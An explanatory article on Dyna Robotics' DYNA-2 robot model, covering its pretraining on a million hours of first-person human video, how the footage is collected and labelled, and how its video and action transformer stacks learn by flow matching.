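# DYNA-2, Dyna Robotics' world-action model pretrained on a million hours of human video

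## What is DYNA-2, and why train a robot on video of people?

DYNA-2 is an AI model that controls robots by turning images from their cameras into arm movements. Dyna Robotics, a company in Redwood City, California, announced it on 10 August 2026. The company builds robots for repetitive manual work such as folding napkins and towels. Unusually, Dyna first trained the model on more than a million hours of video of people doing everyday tasks, filmed from the person's own point of view, and used no recordings of robots at that stage.

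In its press release, Dyna Robotics (2026) called DYNA-2 the first robot foundation model (a large, broadly trained model that developers adapt to particular jobs) to learn from over a million hours of data. Dyna equated this to 170 years of waking experience, which is about right for someone awake 16 hours a day.

Dyna also claimed in a headline to have found the "first true scaling law in robotics". A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a measure of performance to the amount of training data. According to a summary of Dyna's technical report reposted by gmagazine, the company trained on four datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours, each containing the smaller ones. Dyna wrote that performance rose smoothly with each addition of human video.

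The remaining claim is that in a deployment at a location new to the model, 87% of DYNA-2's results met the customer's standard for finished work, compared with 46% for its predecessor, DYNA-1. These quality pass rates differ from task success rates, which measure how often the robot completes the task at all. For example, a robot that folds a towel crookedly has completed the task but may still fail on quality.

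Dyna Robotics published the release at noon Eastern time and reissued it about three and a half hours later with a correction it described only as "a minor text change". Outsiders cannot download the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), code or dataset, as the newsletter topicqueue pointed out in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. The technical report is on Dyna's own website.

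### The company

Lindon Gao, York Yang and Jason Ma founded Dyna in 2024. Gao, the chief executive, and Yang had previously started Caper AI, a maker of smart shopping carts, and sold it to the grocery delivery company Instacart for $350 million (Goldman, 2025, *Instacart bought his self-checkout startup for $350M*). Ma is a former research scientist at Google DeepMind.

Dyna Robotics raised a seed round of $23.5 million in March 2025 and a Series A round of $120 million that September, according to The Robot Report. The Information put the company's value at around $100 million at the seed round. By the Series A it was above $600 million, according to OODA Loop's *Dyna Robotics Raises $120 Million in Funding From Nvidia, Amazon*, and the venture arms of Nvidia, Amazon and Salesforce had invested. *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) relayed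 a Business Insider report of 2 December 2026 that Dyna was in talks to raise $300 million at a $3 billion valuation. The round had not closed, and Dyna declined to comment.

Dyna makes both the robots and the models that run them. Ma explained why in an October 2026 interview, TMTPost's *对话Dyna Robotics* ("A conversation with Dyna Robotics"). He said customers pay for a machine that does the job and don't know or care what kind of model is inside it. The kind of model still matters to Dyna because it determines what data the company has to collect.

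### How a robot learns to fold a towel

A *robot policy* is the program that controls a robot. For example, a robot with two arms and a gripper on each might have to fold a crumpled towel on a table. The policy takes in camera images, readings from the robot's joints and an instruction such as "fold the towel", and outputs the next short stretch of movement. The robot moves, the cameras send new images, and the cycle repeats until the towel is folded.

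Nobody can write out rules for every shape a crumpled towel might take, so developers commonly train the policy by imitation. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, a person guides the robot through the fold many times while a computer records the camera and joint-sensor readings at each moment (the observation, *o*) and the robot's next movement (the action, *a*). Training then adjusts the policy, π, until its output π(*o*) is close to the recorded *a* across the whole dataset. A common measure of closeness is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of (π(*o*) − *a*)² over all the recorded pairs. If the person moved the gripper 3 centimetres to the left and the policy predicts 1 centimetre, the error is 2 and its square is 4. A lower MSE is better, and squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

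Suppose the robot, now working on its own, grips the towel slightly too far from the corner. The cloth may now hang in a way that no demonstration covered. The policy then has no close example to follow, and the next movement is likely to be worse. This is why the amount and variety of data matter. According to an explainer from the Stanford AI Lab, the robot needs to know how to act in every situation it might meet, and larger datasets are likely to contain more of those situations.

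The same explainer lists a subtler difficulty: a policy is trained to minimise prediction error, but its developers want it to complete tasks. A policy can match the demonstrator almost perfectly for most of a fold but miss the corner when it grasps, and so drop the towel despite a tiny average error. Evidence that DYNA-2's prediction error follows a scaling law therefore does not automatically show that the amount of work it completes does too.

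### The shortage of robot data

The usual way to get demonstrations is *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot by hand while a computer records its images and movements. Dyna called the method "expensive, slow, and unscalable". The company has an interest in saying so, but arithmetic supports the claim. One operator with one robot produces at most an hour of data per hour of work. At 2,000 working hours a year, collecting a million hours would take 500 operators a year, each with a robot, not counting the time spent resetting the task between attempts.

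Existing collections of robot recordings are therefore small. Two well-known ones, *DROID* and *AgiBot-World*, hold about 350 and 2,900 hours, according to a reader's notes on *DreamDojo* (2026), a project that trained a video model on 44,000 hours of human video. Dyna's million hours of human video is more than 300 times as long as the larger robot set. Language model developers didn't have quite this problem, because people had already written the text for their own reasons. Ma told TMTPost that robotics still has less data than language models had at the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

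Robot recordings are also specific to the robot that made them. Researchers call a particular body an *embodiment*, such as a human, a two-armed robot with grippers, or a robot with five-fingered hands. A recording from the towel-folding robot consists of the positions of its joints and how far its grippers are open. If Dyna replaces the grippers with five-fingered hands, the old recordings contain nothing about how to move a finger. New recordings are also harder to collect. Ma said in the same interview that such hands are much more difficult to steer remotely than grippers, and that operators struggle to do it at speed.

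Robots already at work are another source of robot data. Gao told The Robot Report in 2025 that each customer deployment generates high-quality data that improves the models. But a robot has to be good enough to deploy before it can supply any data, and most of that data will come from the jobs it already does, such as folding napkins.

### What video of people offers, and what it lacks

*Egocentric video* is filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task, usually with a camera on the head. Someone folding laundry at home can record it without a robot. The footage shows many things a robot needs to handle correctly, such as how a towel sags between two hands, how a corner slips loose, and how the top layer drags the one beneath it. Cloth behaves this way whether fingers or grippers hold it.

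Training on human video lets Dyna gather data without needing a robot and a trained operator for every hour. "Action data is scarce, but video is everywhere," Ma said in the press release. That slightly overstates the supply, because first-person footage of household and workshop tasks is much narrower than video in general. People still had to film Dyna's footage, which came from data partners and the company's own recording operation, topicqueue reported.

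The larger problem is that video contains no action data. Imitation learning needs observations paired with actions, but a recording of a person folding a towel has no joint readings or motor commands. Dyna therefore uses *pseudo-action labels*, which are estimates from the video of what the person did. Software tracks the hands in three dimensions and derives the position of the wrist and whether the hand is grasping. Dyna's phrase "pure video" needs some qualification, because the model also learns from these estimated human actions during pretraining. The *DreamDojo* project instead used "latent actions", a learned numerical code that replaces the missing labels.

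Human and robot bodies also differ. A person may separate two layers of cloth by rubbing them between finger and thumb, which a plain gripper cannot copy. Dyna's approach depends on *cross-embodiment transfer*, where skill learned from one body improves the control of another, and it is not obvious in advance how much human skill will transfer. Ma says the closer a robot's shape is to a person's, the better the transfer. With that in mind, Dyna gave its newer hardware a roughly human upper body on a wheeled base, without legs or five-fingered hands. Ma regards fingered hands as basic research for now because the hardware is not mature enough for customers.

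### From a vision-language-action model to a world-action model

Training happens in two stages because a human's movements cannot directly drive a robot's joints. The first, *pretraining*, is broad training on a large, general body of data, which for DYNA-2 is the million hours of human video. The second, *post-training*, also called fine-tuning, is a shorter round on data from the specific robot and task. Dyna still needs robot data, but it claims to need far less of it, "just a few hours" for a new task or robot.

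Developers used two-stage training before DYNA-2, but with a different starting point. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot policy built by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it to output actions. DYNA-1, which Dyna launched in spring 2025, is a VLA. This approach is appealing because the pretrained model already connects words with things, so a VLA can identify a blue towel on request, even in a laundry that wasn't in its training data. But images and text contain much less information about how to move. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA paper, reports that VLAs consequently generalise well across meanings but poorly to physical motions that were missing from their training, particularly in new surroundings.

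DYNA-2 is another kind of model, a *world-action model* (WAM). A WAM is a robot policy built on a video-generation model and trained to predict both future video and actions. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* places WAMs in the overlap between ordinary robot policies and world models, which are both older. An ordinary robot policy takes an observation and an instruction and outputs an action, while a world model takes the present state and an action and predicts what comes next. Given an image of two grippers holding a towel by its corners, a WAM learns to predict both the grippers' next movement and the frames in which the towel's far edge swings over and settles.

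According to the same NVIDIA article, WAMs were a small part of the field as late as October 2025, but new papers on them now appear almost daily. Their designs vary. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can generate video and actions together, either one before the other, or each separately. The paper argues that existing WAMs differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to tell which design choice helps.

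A video-generation model is well suited to human video because it can learn to predict the next frames without action labels. A developer could also train a VLA on the same footage by adding pseudo-action labels. Dyna changed both the kind of model and the source of its pretraining data between DYNA-1 and DYNA-2, so any improvement could come from either change.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

In machine learning, "zero-shot" describes a model's performance on something it had no training examples of. The term has two meanings in discussions of DYNA-2, and they are easy to confuse.

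*Zero-shot on robot data* means that the model is tested on robot recordings after pretraining, without having trained on any. Dyna gives it the camera images from a recorded robot task, perhaps a teleoperated towel fold, and compares the actions it predicts with those the robot took. No robot moves during this test. The prediction error indicates how much the model has learned about robot movement from human video alone.

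*Zero-shot at a site* means running a robot at a customer location that appeared in none of its training data, after post-training elsewhere. Dyna was already using "zero-shot" this way when Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that DYNA-1 had achieved "zero-shot generalization" by folding napkins at a customer's premises. The robot had practiced folding napkins extensively, but never at that site.

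The 87% quality pass rate is zero-shot with respect to the customer's site. It doesn't show that a model trained only on human video can do acceptable work there, which would be a far more remarkable result.

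## What is in the million hours of video, and how does it become training data?

DYNA-2's pretraining footage shows people cooking, tidying, folding and assembling things, according to topicqueue. People do these tasks mostly with their hands in front of them, where a two-armed robot also has its grippers. Little else about the content is public. Dyna's press release has no count of the people, homes or workplaces in the footage, and no breakdown by activity. According to the summary on gmagazine, the footage came from several sources, and Dyna kept their proportions the same in the smaller training sets it drew from the full million hours.

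A million hours is about 171 years at 16 waking hours a day, close to Dyna's figure of 170. But people spend only part of their waking hours on tasks like folding and assembly. At 2,000 working hours a year, a million hours is 500 years of full-time manual work.

### Who filmed it

The largest supplier of the footage was Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley data company, according to a promotional article about the company, ifeng's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！* (2026) ("World's largest, and Google and Figure are queuing to buy"). Dyna's press release doesn't name any suppliers. The article doesn't give Maxinsights' share of the footage, which could be well under half if there were many suppliers.

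According to the article, Maxinsights has more than 5,000 collectors and can film 450,000 hours a month. At that rate, the company could film DYNA-2's million hours in a little over two months. TMTPost's *对话Maxinsights* ("A conversation with Maxinsights"), a November 2026 interview with the founder, Yuan Yuguang, gives the same monthly figure, which Yuan called a peak, but only 4,000 collectors. Both sets of numbers are plausible, because 90 to 113 hours a month per collector is four to five hours per working day, which someone could film by wearing a camera while doing an ordinary job.

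There is little independent confirmation. Dina (2026), in *Maxinsights*, also reported 5,000 contractors and a $30 million investment from Peak XV and others, but the headcount may well have come from the company.

According to Yuan, Maxinsights' first order for first-person video, in 2025, was for 200 hours. The company had 20,000 hours by the end of that year, 200,000 in early 2026 and nearly 2 million by November. If those figures are right, its early-2026 stock could have supplied at most a fifth of Dyna's million hours, and any additional footage Dyna bought from Maxinsights was only months old when DYNA-2 launched in August.

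Maxinsights' collectors include homemakers, restaurant cooks, workshop staff, fruit pickers, car mechanics and carers for the elderly. The company uses software to look for gaps in the collection, such as too few repair shops, and sends people and cameras to fill them. It also changes the filming locations every two weeks to avoid repeatedly recording the same places.

### Pay, consent and price

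Neither Dyna's press release nor the ifeng article covers what collectors earn or how they give consent. Reporting on other companies gives some idea of conditions in the industry. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("For 10 yuan an hour, she sold herself to robots"; Yi, 2026) describes a garment factory in China that gave its sewing workers head cameras and paid them an extra 10 yuan an hour, about $1.40, to wear them. Nearly everyone in the factory was soon wearing one. Many of the workers did not care where the video went or what it was for.

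Mifeng, a data company that grew out of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, pays collectors 20 yuan per valid hour of video, or up to 45 yuan with daily bonuses. It rejects unusable video and charges collectors 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the equipment. Someone who delivers four valid hours in a day at the basic rate earns 80 yuan and keeps 41 to 61 after rent, or about 10 to 15 yuan per valid hour.

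Consent is a harder problem than pay. Workers may find it hard to refuse a camera that their employer gives to everyone on the floor. In a home, a head camera also records screens, letters, and relatives and visitors who may not have agreed to be filmed. Maxinsights' earlier headset had a 270-degree field of view, which keeps the hands in the picture but also records more of the room.

Yi put the selling price of data collected without a robot at 100 to 300 yuan an hour, or about $14 to $43 at seven yuan to the dollar. At that price, a million hours would cost $14 million to $43 million, about 10% to 30% of the $143.5 million that Dyna raised in 2025. Dyna's release also mentions a path to 10 million hours, which would cost $140 million to $430 million. The $300 million round that Dyna was reportedly negotiating in December might not cover that.

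These are Chinese prices, and Dyna may have paid more or less. Maxinsights expects annual recurring revenue of about $250 million for 2026. Dividing that by the hours it would film in a year at peak capacity gives about $46 an hour, close to the top of Yi's range. This is a rough check, since the company has not filmed at peak capacity all year and may sell the same hour to several customers.

Teleoperation occupies a robot that yields only a few hours of data a day, according to ifeng. By contrast, topicqueue reported on Ego-OSCAR, an open design for a head-mounted camera rig whose parts cost under $200.

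The low cost of entry has attracted many competitors. The start-up microagi pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working, according to *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots* (Stanciuc, 2026). *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai recruits gig workers for the same purpose and has three frontier AI labs as customers. The Chinese retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours of video within two years, with up to 600,000 participants.

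### How it compares with other collections

In February 2026, *DreamDojo* described its human video dataset as the largest yet for pretraining a world model. Dyna's dataset has about 22 times as many hours of video.

| Collection or model | Hours of human video | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *DreamDojo* | 44,711 | *[Paper Notes] DreamDojo* (2026) |
| JD's JoyAI-RA 0.5 | over 53,000 | topicqueue |
| NVIDIA's GR00T 2 | over 400,000 | Yi |
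| DYNA-2 | over 1,000,000 | Dyna Robotics |

At least one other video collection is about as long as Dyna's. Label Studio's *One Million Hours of Human Video* describes HumanNet, a corpus of roughly a million hours of first-person footage. Dyna claims to have the first robot model pretrained on that much video, so the existence of a dataset like HumanNet does not contradict it.

The length of a video dataset is a poor measure of its variety, which matters because a model probably learns less from the tenth hour in one kitchen than from the first hour in another. *DreamDojo*'s crowdsourced footage covers homes, shops, transport, food and repair work, with more than 6,000 skills and 1.1 million scenes, or between two and three minutes per scene. Maxinsights has delivered 2 million hours and claims 50,000 scenes, or 40 hours per scene. The two projects almost certainly count scenes differently,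 so the gap is smaller than it looks.

In DoNews' *专访简智朱雁鸣* (2026) ("Interview with Zhu Yanming of Jianzhi"), Zhu, a co-founder of the data supplier Jianzhi, said that some customers who bought 50,000 or 100,000 hours of data saw slower improvement than they expected and lost enthusiasm for buying more. Zhu largely blamed imprecise data. That explanation suits Jianzhi's business, since it sells more elaborate recording equipment, but imprecision is a real risk when software has to estimate every action from pictures.

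### From a video clip to a training example

Maxinsights and several research groups have described how to turn raw video into the kind of training data Dyna uses. For example, Xie, Wang and colleagues turned mixed human videos into 2.2 million short episodes by filtering for hands, reconstructing the space around them, cutting the video into segments and matching each segment with text (*Learning Human-Intention Priors from Large-Scale Human Demonstrations for Robotic Manipulation*, 2026).

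Suppose a collector in a kitchen films six seconds of opening a bottle. At 30 frames a second, the clip has 180 frames.

**Filtering.** Software first removes footage with no useful activity. Yuan's examples are a collector playing with a phone or scratching an itch. Maxinsights also looks for staged scenes and slipped headsets. The bottle clip passes because both hands are in view and handling an object.

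Yuan said it was hard to judge what share of footage fails, because rejected material goes back through the process. The ifeng article shows how losses add up. If footage has to pass four checks and 95% passes each one, 81% (0.95⁴) survives, so collectors would have to film about 1.23 million hours to deliver a million. If 99% passes each check, 96% survives.

**Camera tracking.** The camera moves with the collector's head, so a hand can shift in the picture while staying still in the room. Software corrects for this with a technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map of the surroundings and works out the camera's position within it. If *p* is the wrist's position relative to the camera, *R* the camera's orientation and *c* the camera's position in the room, then the wrist's position in the room is

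*w* = *Rp* + *c*.

Suppose the left hand holds the bottle still, with the wrist 10 centimetres to the right of the camera, and the collector leans 2 centimetres to the right without turning. The wrist is then 8 centimetres to the right of the camera. Adding the camera's 2 centimetres of movement gives 10 again, so the software correctly records that the hand did not move. Without the correction, the label would show the hand moving 2 centimetres to the left.

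Small errors in the camera's estimated position build up as the collector walks. In a Maxinsights demonstration, a collector leaves a room, walks a loop and returns, and the calculated path ends close to where it began. This is a reasonable test of accumulated error, although the company chose the clip.

**Hand tracking.** Next, software estimates the three-dimensional position of the wrist and fingers in every frame, which works only if the hands are in view. Maxinsights began with GoPro cameras, but hands kept leaving the picture, so it moved to a headset with six cameras and then to a lighter one with four.

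**Pseudo-action labels.** The software then converts hand positions into labels that resemble a robot's actions. A simple label for one moment contains the change in wrist position (*w*ₜ₊₁ − *w*ₜ), the change in wrist orientation, and a grasp signal *g* that is 0 for an open hand and 1 for a closed one. In the bottle clip, the left hand stays closed and nearly still. The right hand closes on the cap, turns perhaps 90 degrees, opens, turns back and closes again, repeating this until the cap comes loose and it can lift the cap away.

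A robot with a gripper could follow that sequence. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also treats the human hand as if it were a robot's hand, so that unannotated video fits the format of robot data.

However, the conversion loses detail. Some people open a bottle by rolling the cap between thumb and finger while the wrist stays still. A label that includes only wrist movement and grasp would show a closed hand that barely moves, even though the video shows the cap turning.

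**Text.** Finally, a model writes descriptions of the clip. Maxinsights arranges them in layers, from the setting down to the individual movement. In its example, the layers are a hotel room, cleaning the room, putting away a kettle, and placing the kettle on the table with both hands. The bottle clip might be labeled "kitchen", "prepare a drink", "open the bottle" and "twist the cap with the right hand".

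Each finished example combines the video frames, the text and, where available, the pseudo-action labels. Software does 98% of Maxinsights' quality checks, and staff handle the cases where the software's result is uncertain.

### Where the labels go wrong

Opening a bottle is a difficult case for hand tracking because the hands cross, the bottle hides some of the fingers and a quick twist blurs the picture.

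Blur mainly adds error to the estimated position. Suppose the right wrist is still, but the software places it at 10.0, 10.8 and 10.0 centimetres in three successive frames. The labels then show it moving 0.8 centimetres one way and 0.8 centimetres back, which at 30 frames a second is a speed of 24 centimetres a second. A model that correctly predicts no movement gets a squared error of 0.64 on each label.

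With enough data, errors of this kind do limited harm, because a model trained to minimise mean squared error learns to predict the average label for a given situation, and random errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average.

Hidden fingers are a worse problem because the errors can all go in the same direction. The bottle and cap cover the fingertips just as the hand closes on them. If the software tends to mistake hidden fingers for open ones, another million hours of the same labels will reinforce the model's tendency to let go when it should hold on. Post-training can correct some of this, since a robot's own sensors record whether its gripper is open.

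Maxinsights claims that in an internal test, the latest version of its tracking model, MaxEgo, more than halved the main error measure on difficult cases. The remaining error could still be large. Yuan's standard for good data is tracking accurate to within millimetres.

*DreamDojo* does not use hand tracking, because tracking fails when something blocks the view of the hands and misses the movement of the arms and the rest of the body. It uses latent actions instead, which a model learns from changes between frames. These cover every kind of movement but have no direct physical meaning. Wrist positions are easier to relate to a robot arm, and losing information about how people walk matters less for robots that work at a table.

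Label errors affect evaluation as well as training. Dyna set aside 100 hours of human video to test its models, and the "correct" actions in that video must also be estimates. A model that predicts what the hand really did can therefore score worse than one that reproduces the tracker's mistakes.

Even perfect tracking would leave out force. A person grips a tight cap much harder than a loose one, but the two grips can look nearly identical on camera. Yi's article lists force and touch among the things that video can hardly recover, and Maxinsights itself ranks contact information as the hardest kind to measure and the most valuable. Genesis AI, another robotics company, combined first-person video with recordings from sensor gloves for its GENE-26.5 model. Gloves supply some of the missing information, but everyone who collects data needs a pair.

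### How much of it is "pure video"?

The more of the million hours that carry pseudo-action labels, the less accurate Dyna's phrase "pure video" is. The summary on gmagazine doesn't include the number of labelled hours. However, to test the effect of adding video without action labels, Dyna combined 250,000 labelled hours with up to 750,000 hours of video only. So at least 250,000 hours had labels, about 86 times the length of the *AgiBot-World* robot dataset.

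The two parts of that experiment add up to exactly a million hours. Dyna may have had labels for only a quarter of its footage, or it may have had labels for all of it and ignored three quarters of them for the test. Maxinsights says that more than 1.5 million hours of its video already come with hand tracking and text, which gives some support to the second possibility.

"Pure video" fairly describes what the collectors recorded, but it is misleading as a description of the training data because about a quarter of the footage, and perhaps all of it, came with estimated actions.

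## How does the model learn from video and produce robot movements?

DYNA-2 has one part that handles video and another that handles actions. In pretraining, the video part learns to predict the next frames of footage from a person's head camera, and the action part learns to predict the hand movements given by the pseudo-action labels. On a robot, the video part processes the latest camera images, and the action part uses the result to generate the next short stretch of movement. Most public information about this design comes from gmagazine's summary of Dyna's technical report, and topicqueue gives the same outline.

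### The parts and how they connect

DYNA-2 is built on a video-diffusion backbone, a model that generates video by starting with random noise and removing it in steps until a clear clip remains. Developers train such a model by adding noise to real clips and having it learn to remove the noise. To restore a noisy clip of someone lifting a towel, the model has to represent where the cloth is, which hand holds it and how it is likely to fall. This information is also useful for deciding how a robot should move.

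Neither gmagazine nor Dyna's press release names the backbone. Developers usually start with an existing one. For example, *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds a very similar robot model on Wan2.2-5B, an open video generator with about 5 billion parameters. If Dyna also started with an existing backbone, DYNA-2 inherited whatever that backbone had learned from other video, which could include footage of robots. Dyna's claim to have pretrained on no robot data would then apply only to its own training.

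The model divides its input into small pieces, such as a patch of a video frame or one moment of movement, and represents each piece as a list of numbers called a *token*. A transformer, the type of network also used in language models, then processes the tokens in a series of layers. Each layer uses a process called attention to update every token with information from other tokens.

DYNA-2 is a *mixture of transformers*, in which video tokens and action tokens go through separate stacks of layers but can attend to each other. Separate stacks make sense because the two kinds of data are so different. A few seconds of video needs far more tokens than a few seconds of movement, and layers that represent cloth well may not represent wrist angles well. Developers can also make the action stack much smaller. *Fast-WAM*'s action stack, for example, has about 1 billion parameters, compared with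 5 billion for its video stack.

Dyna gave its action stack fewer layers than the video stack and connected the two early in the video stack. According to gmagazine, Dyna found that this shortened the robot's reaction time without hurting performance. Presumably the robot's computer can skip the later video layers when it only needs an action.

The robot's joint readings go straight to the action stack, which needs a precise starting point. Cameras may not show exactly how far an elbow is bent, especially when a towel covers the gripper. This also keeps the video stack free of anything tied to a particular robot. *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) feeds joint readings to the action part of its model too.

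A *mask* controls which tokens can attend to which others. DYNA-2's video tokens have a causal mask, so tokens from one frame can attend to earlier frames but not later ones. The model's representation of the present therefore cannot depend on future frames. As *GlanceWAM* (2026) explains of two other WAMs, this lets developers remove the future frames at run time without any loss. Without the mask, the policy could learn to rely on future frames, which a working robot doesn't have.

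The model generates a whole *action chunk* at once, which in *Fast-WAM* is 32 consecutive actions, and each action token can attend to both earlier and later ones in the chunk. When a gripper reaches for the corner of a towel, its speed early in the chunk should depend on where it has to stop, so the early actions need information about the later ones. The action tokens also attend to the context video tokens, which represent frames the cameras have already recorded.

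Only video tokens attend to text, so the instruction reaches the action stack only indirectly. "Pick up the blue towel" changes how the video stack represents the scene, and the action stack works from that representation. In *Fast-WAM*, by contrast, every token attends to the text. gmagazine's summary doesn't give Dyna's reason, but one plausible benefit is that the action layers can't learn to link a familiar phrase directly to a habitual movement and ignore where the towel is. But if the video stack fails to represent part of an instruction, such as "slowly", the action stack has no other way to get it.

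### Flow matching with a single number

DYNA-2 learns to generate both video and actions by *flow matching*, a method closely related to diffusion. Training mixes real data with random noise, and the model learns to predict the direction from one to the other. The equations below follow Yuan and colleagues, and a single-number action is enough to illustrate them.

Suppose a demonstrator moves a gripper 30 centimetres to the left to reach a towel's corner. In units of 10 centimetres, with left as positive, the action is *a* = 3. The training program draws a random number ε, usually between about −2 and 2, and a time *t* between 0 and 1. It then mixes the action with the noise:

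*a*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*a* + *t*ε.

The noised sample is the real action at *t* = 0 and pure noise at *t* = 1. For example, if the real action is 3, the noise ε is −1 and *t* = 0.25, the noised sample is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−1) = 2.

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the sample moves in a straight line from 3 to −1. Its velocity is therefore

*v* = ε − *a* = −1 − 3 = −4.

The model *f* receives the noised sample (2), the time (0.25) and the context *c*, which includes the camera images, instruction and joint readings. It does not receive *a* or ε, and has to predict the velocity. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average over many examples of

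[*f*(*a*ₜ, *t*, *c*) − (ε − *a*)]².

If the model predicts −3.5 instead of −4, the squared error for this example is 0.25.

To generate an action, the trained model starts from noise at *t* = 1 and works back to *t* = 0. If the noise is −1 and the model predicts a velocity of −4, a step of 0.25 subtracts 0.25 × (−4), which moves the sample up by 1 to 0. Three more steps at the same velocity take it through 1 and 2 to 3, the demonstrator's action. A real action chunk contains hundreds of numbers, and the same arithmetic applies to each of them.

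This is more roundabout than predicting 3 directly, but it works better when there are several good actions. Suppose half the demonstrators reach for the left corner (3) and half for the right corner (−3). A model that predicts the action directly minimizes its mean squared error by predicting the average, 0, which sends the gripper to the middle of the towel, where there is no corner to grasp.

With flow matching, the choice of corner depends on the noised sample. A sample of 1 at *t* = 0.5 could come from the left corner with noise of −1, or from the right corner with noise of 5. Noise of 5 is so rare that the left corner is more than 100,000 times as likely. The best prediction is therefore very close to −4, and following it for the remaining half unit of time leads to 3. Other starting noise values lead to −3, and almost none lead to the middle.

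The drawback of flow matching is that random tracking errors don't cancel out. The model learns the whole spread of labels, not just their average, so some of the hand tracker's jitter can end up in the movements it generates.

For video, the single number becomes a long list of them, a compressed code for the future frames called a *latent*. The noised sample, velocity and loss have the same form. Yuan and colleagues add the two losses together,

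*L* = *L*(action) + λ*L*(video),

where λ sets how much weight the video gets.

### Two velocity fields and "joint denoising"

A *velocity field* is the function that gives a velocity for every possible sample and time. A developer could train a single field for video and actions together, in which the direction for the action depends on both the noised action and the noised video. According to gmagazine, DYNA-2 instead has two separate *marginal* fields:

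- for the video *x*, *f*(video) takes *x*ₜ, *t* and the context;
- for the action *a*, *f*(action) takes *a*ₜ, *t* and the context.

The action field doesn't take the noised future video as input. "Marginal" means that the action field covers all the futures that could follow from the context rather than one in particular. If a robot could take the towel by either corner, the video part might generate a clip of the gripper going left while the action part generates a movement to the right. Each would be reasonable alone, but a single field for both video and action could keep them consistent.

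gmagazine calls Dyna's training method "joint denoising". In DYNA-2, "joint" means that the model learns to denoise video and actions in the same training run, from the same context and with some of the same layers. The term is easy to misunderstand because in some other models, video and actions also affect each other during denoising. For example, *Dual-Stream Diffusion for World-Model* (2025) adds noise to each separately and gives each its own loss, but passes information between them through shared attention layers.

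Video prediction shapes the policy only through those shared layers. Suppose the video part predicts that the far edge of a towel will stay flat, but in the real footage it swings inwards. Training on that error adjusts the layers that processed the earlier frames, so that they represent slightly more accurately how the cloth is hanging. The action part also uses the output of those layers, so it gets better information about the cloth without ever receiving a predicted frame.

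Dyna found that training the model to denoise video and actions together worked better than training it on actions alone on all 39 of its robot prediction tasks. This improvement wasn't guaranteed, because predicting video also trains the model to represent details like wallpaper and shadows, which are little use for folding.

Other developers connect the video and action parts differently. Jang and colleagues prevent the action loss from changing the video layers, so only video training shapes them. In *Forward Dynamics Models* (2026), the part that predicts the future takes the action part's internal features as input, so its errors flow back through the action layers during training. This influences the action layers more directly than DYNA-2's shared layers allow.

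### One step of control

Suppose a robot is holding a towel by two corners and has to lay it flat. Its cameras record the scene, and software compresses the images into tokens. The video stack processes these tokens together with the instruction, and the action stack receives the resulting features and the current joint readings.

The action stack starts with random noise in place of every number in the next action chunk, then removes the noise in several steps, using the same video features each time. *Fast-WAM* takes ten steps but runs the video stack only once per chunk, because the camera images don't change while it computes the chunk.

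The model generates no future frames during this process, which saves a lot of time. According to *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026), a model that generates video before acting has to denoise far more tokens for every chunk. *Fast-WAM* produces a chunk in 190 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card, more than four times as fast as earlier WAMs that generate video first. gmagazine gives no comparable figure for DYNA-2's policy.

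gmagazine calls the policy "reactive", because it responds to the latest images and not to a forecast. If someone tugs the towel, the next images show the change, and the robot has no outdated prediction to discard.

### Does DYNA-2 "imagine" before it acts?

In Dyna Robotics' press release, Ma said the model "imagines how the physical world moves before taking action". But according to gmagazine's summary of the company's technical report, the policy "neither generates nor attends to predicted future video" at run time. Taken literally, these statements conflict. The release also describes a "dual next-frame and next-action" architecture, which accurately describes what the model learns to predict in training.

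Jang and colleagues' description of DYNA-2 would partly support Ma. They cite it among models that run the video part once, starting from random noise in place of the future frames, and pass its internal features to the action part. Such a policy never produces a finished video, but it has something like a rough forecast. They tested such features in another world-action model and could predict the robot's coming motion from them, though less accurately than from features of the real future frames.

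However, they mention DYNA-2 only in passing, in a list of several models, and leave it out when they later list the WAMs that use this method. gmagazine's account is more specific and more likely to be right. In that account, the action part attends to the context frames and does not take the noised future video as input.

DYNA-2 learned by predicting how scenes unfold, and its policy uses features shaped by this training. Those features may well contain information about where a falling towel is heading, but there is no good public evidence that the robot generates a prediction of the future and consults it before moving. It doesn't compare several possible outcomes and pick the best. Dyna's engineers also can't rely on a generated clip to learn what the robot is about to do, because the clip and the action may not match.

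### Other orders of prediction

Ma's description better fits DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter WAM that Ye and colleagues released in February 2026. Its backbone generates video from an image. DreamZero generates future frames and actions together so the movement can match the predicted scene, but the robot must wait while the model denoises video over many steps.

*Video Prediction Policy 2* (Chen, 2026) reports that existing world-action models often predict the wrong motion in unfamiliar settings and then act on it. DYNA-2 avoids acting on a bad video, but poor features could still lead to a bad movement.

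DreamZero's order is one of four that Yu and colleagues built into *OpenWAM*. DYNA-2's policy is closest to the decoupled one.

| Order | What the model does at run time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Generates future video and actions together | DreamZero |
| Video, then action | Generates future video, then the movement that would bring it about | One variant of *Fast-WAM* |
| Action, then video | Generates the movement first and can then predict its visible result | *Forward Dynamics Models* |
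| Decoupled | Generates actions or video separately | DYNA-2 |

Some models don't fit neatly into one category. For example, *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) describes a model that alternates video and action tokens in one sequence.

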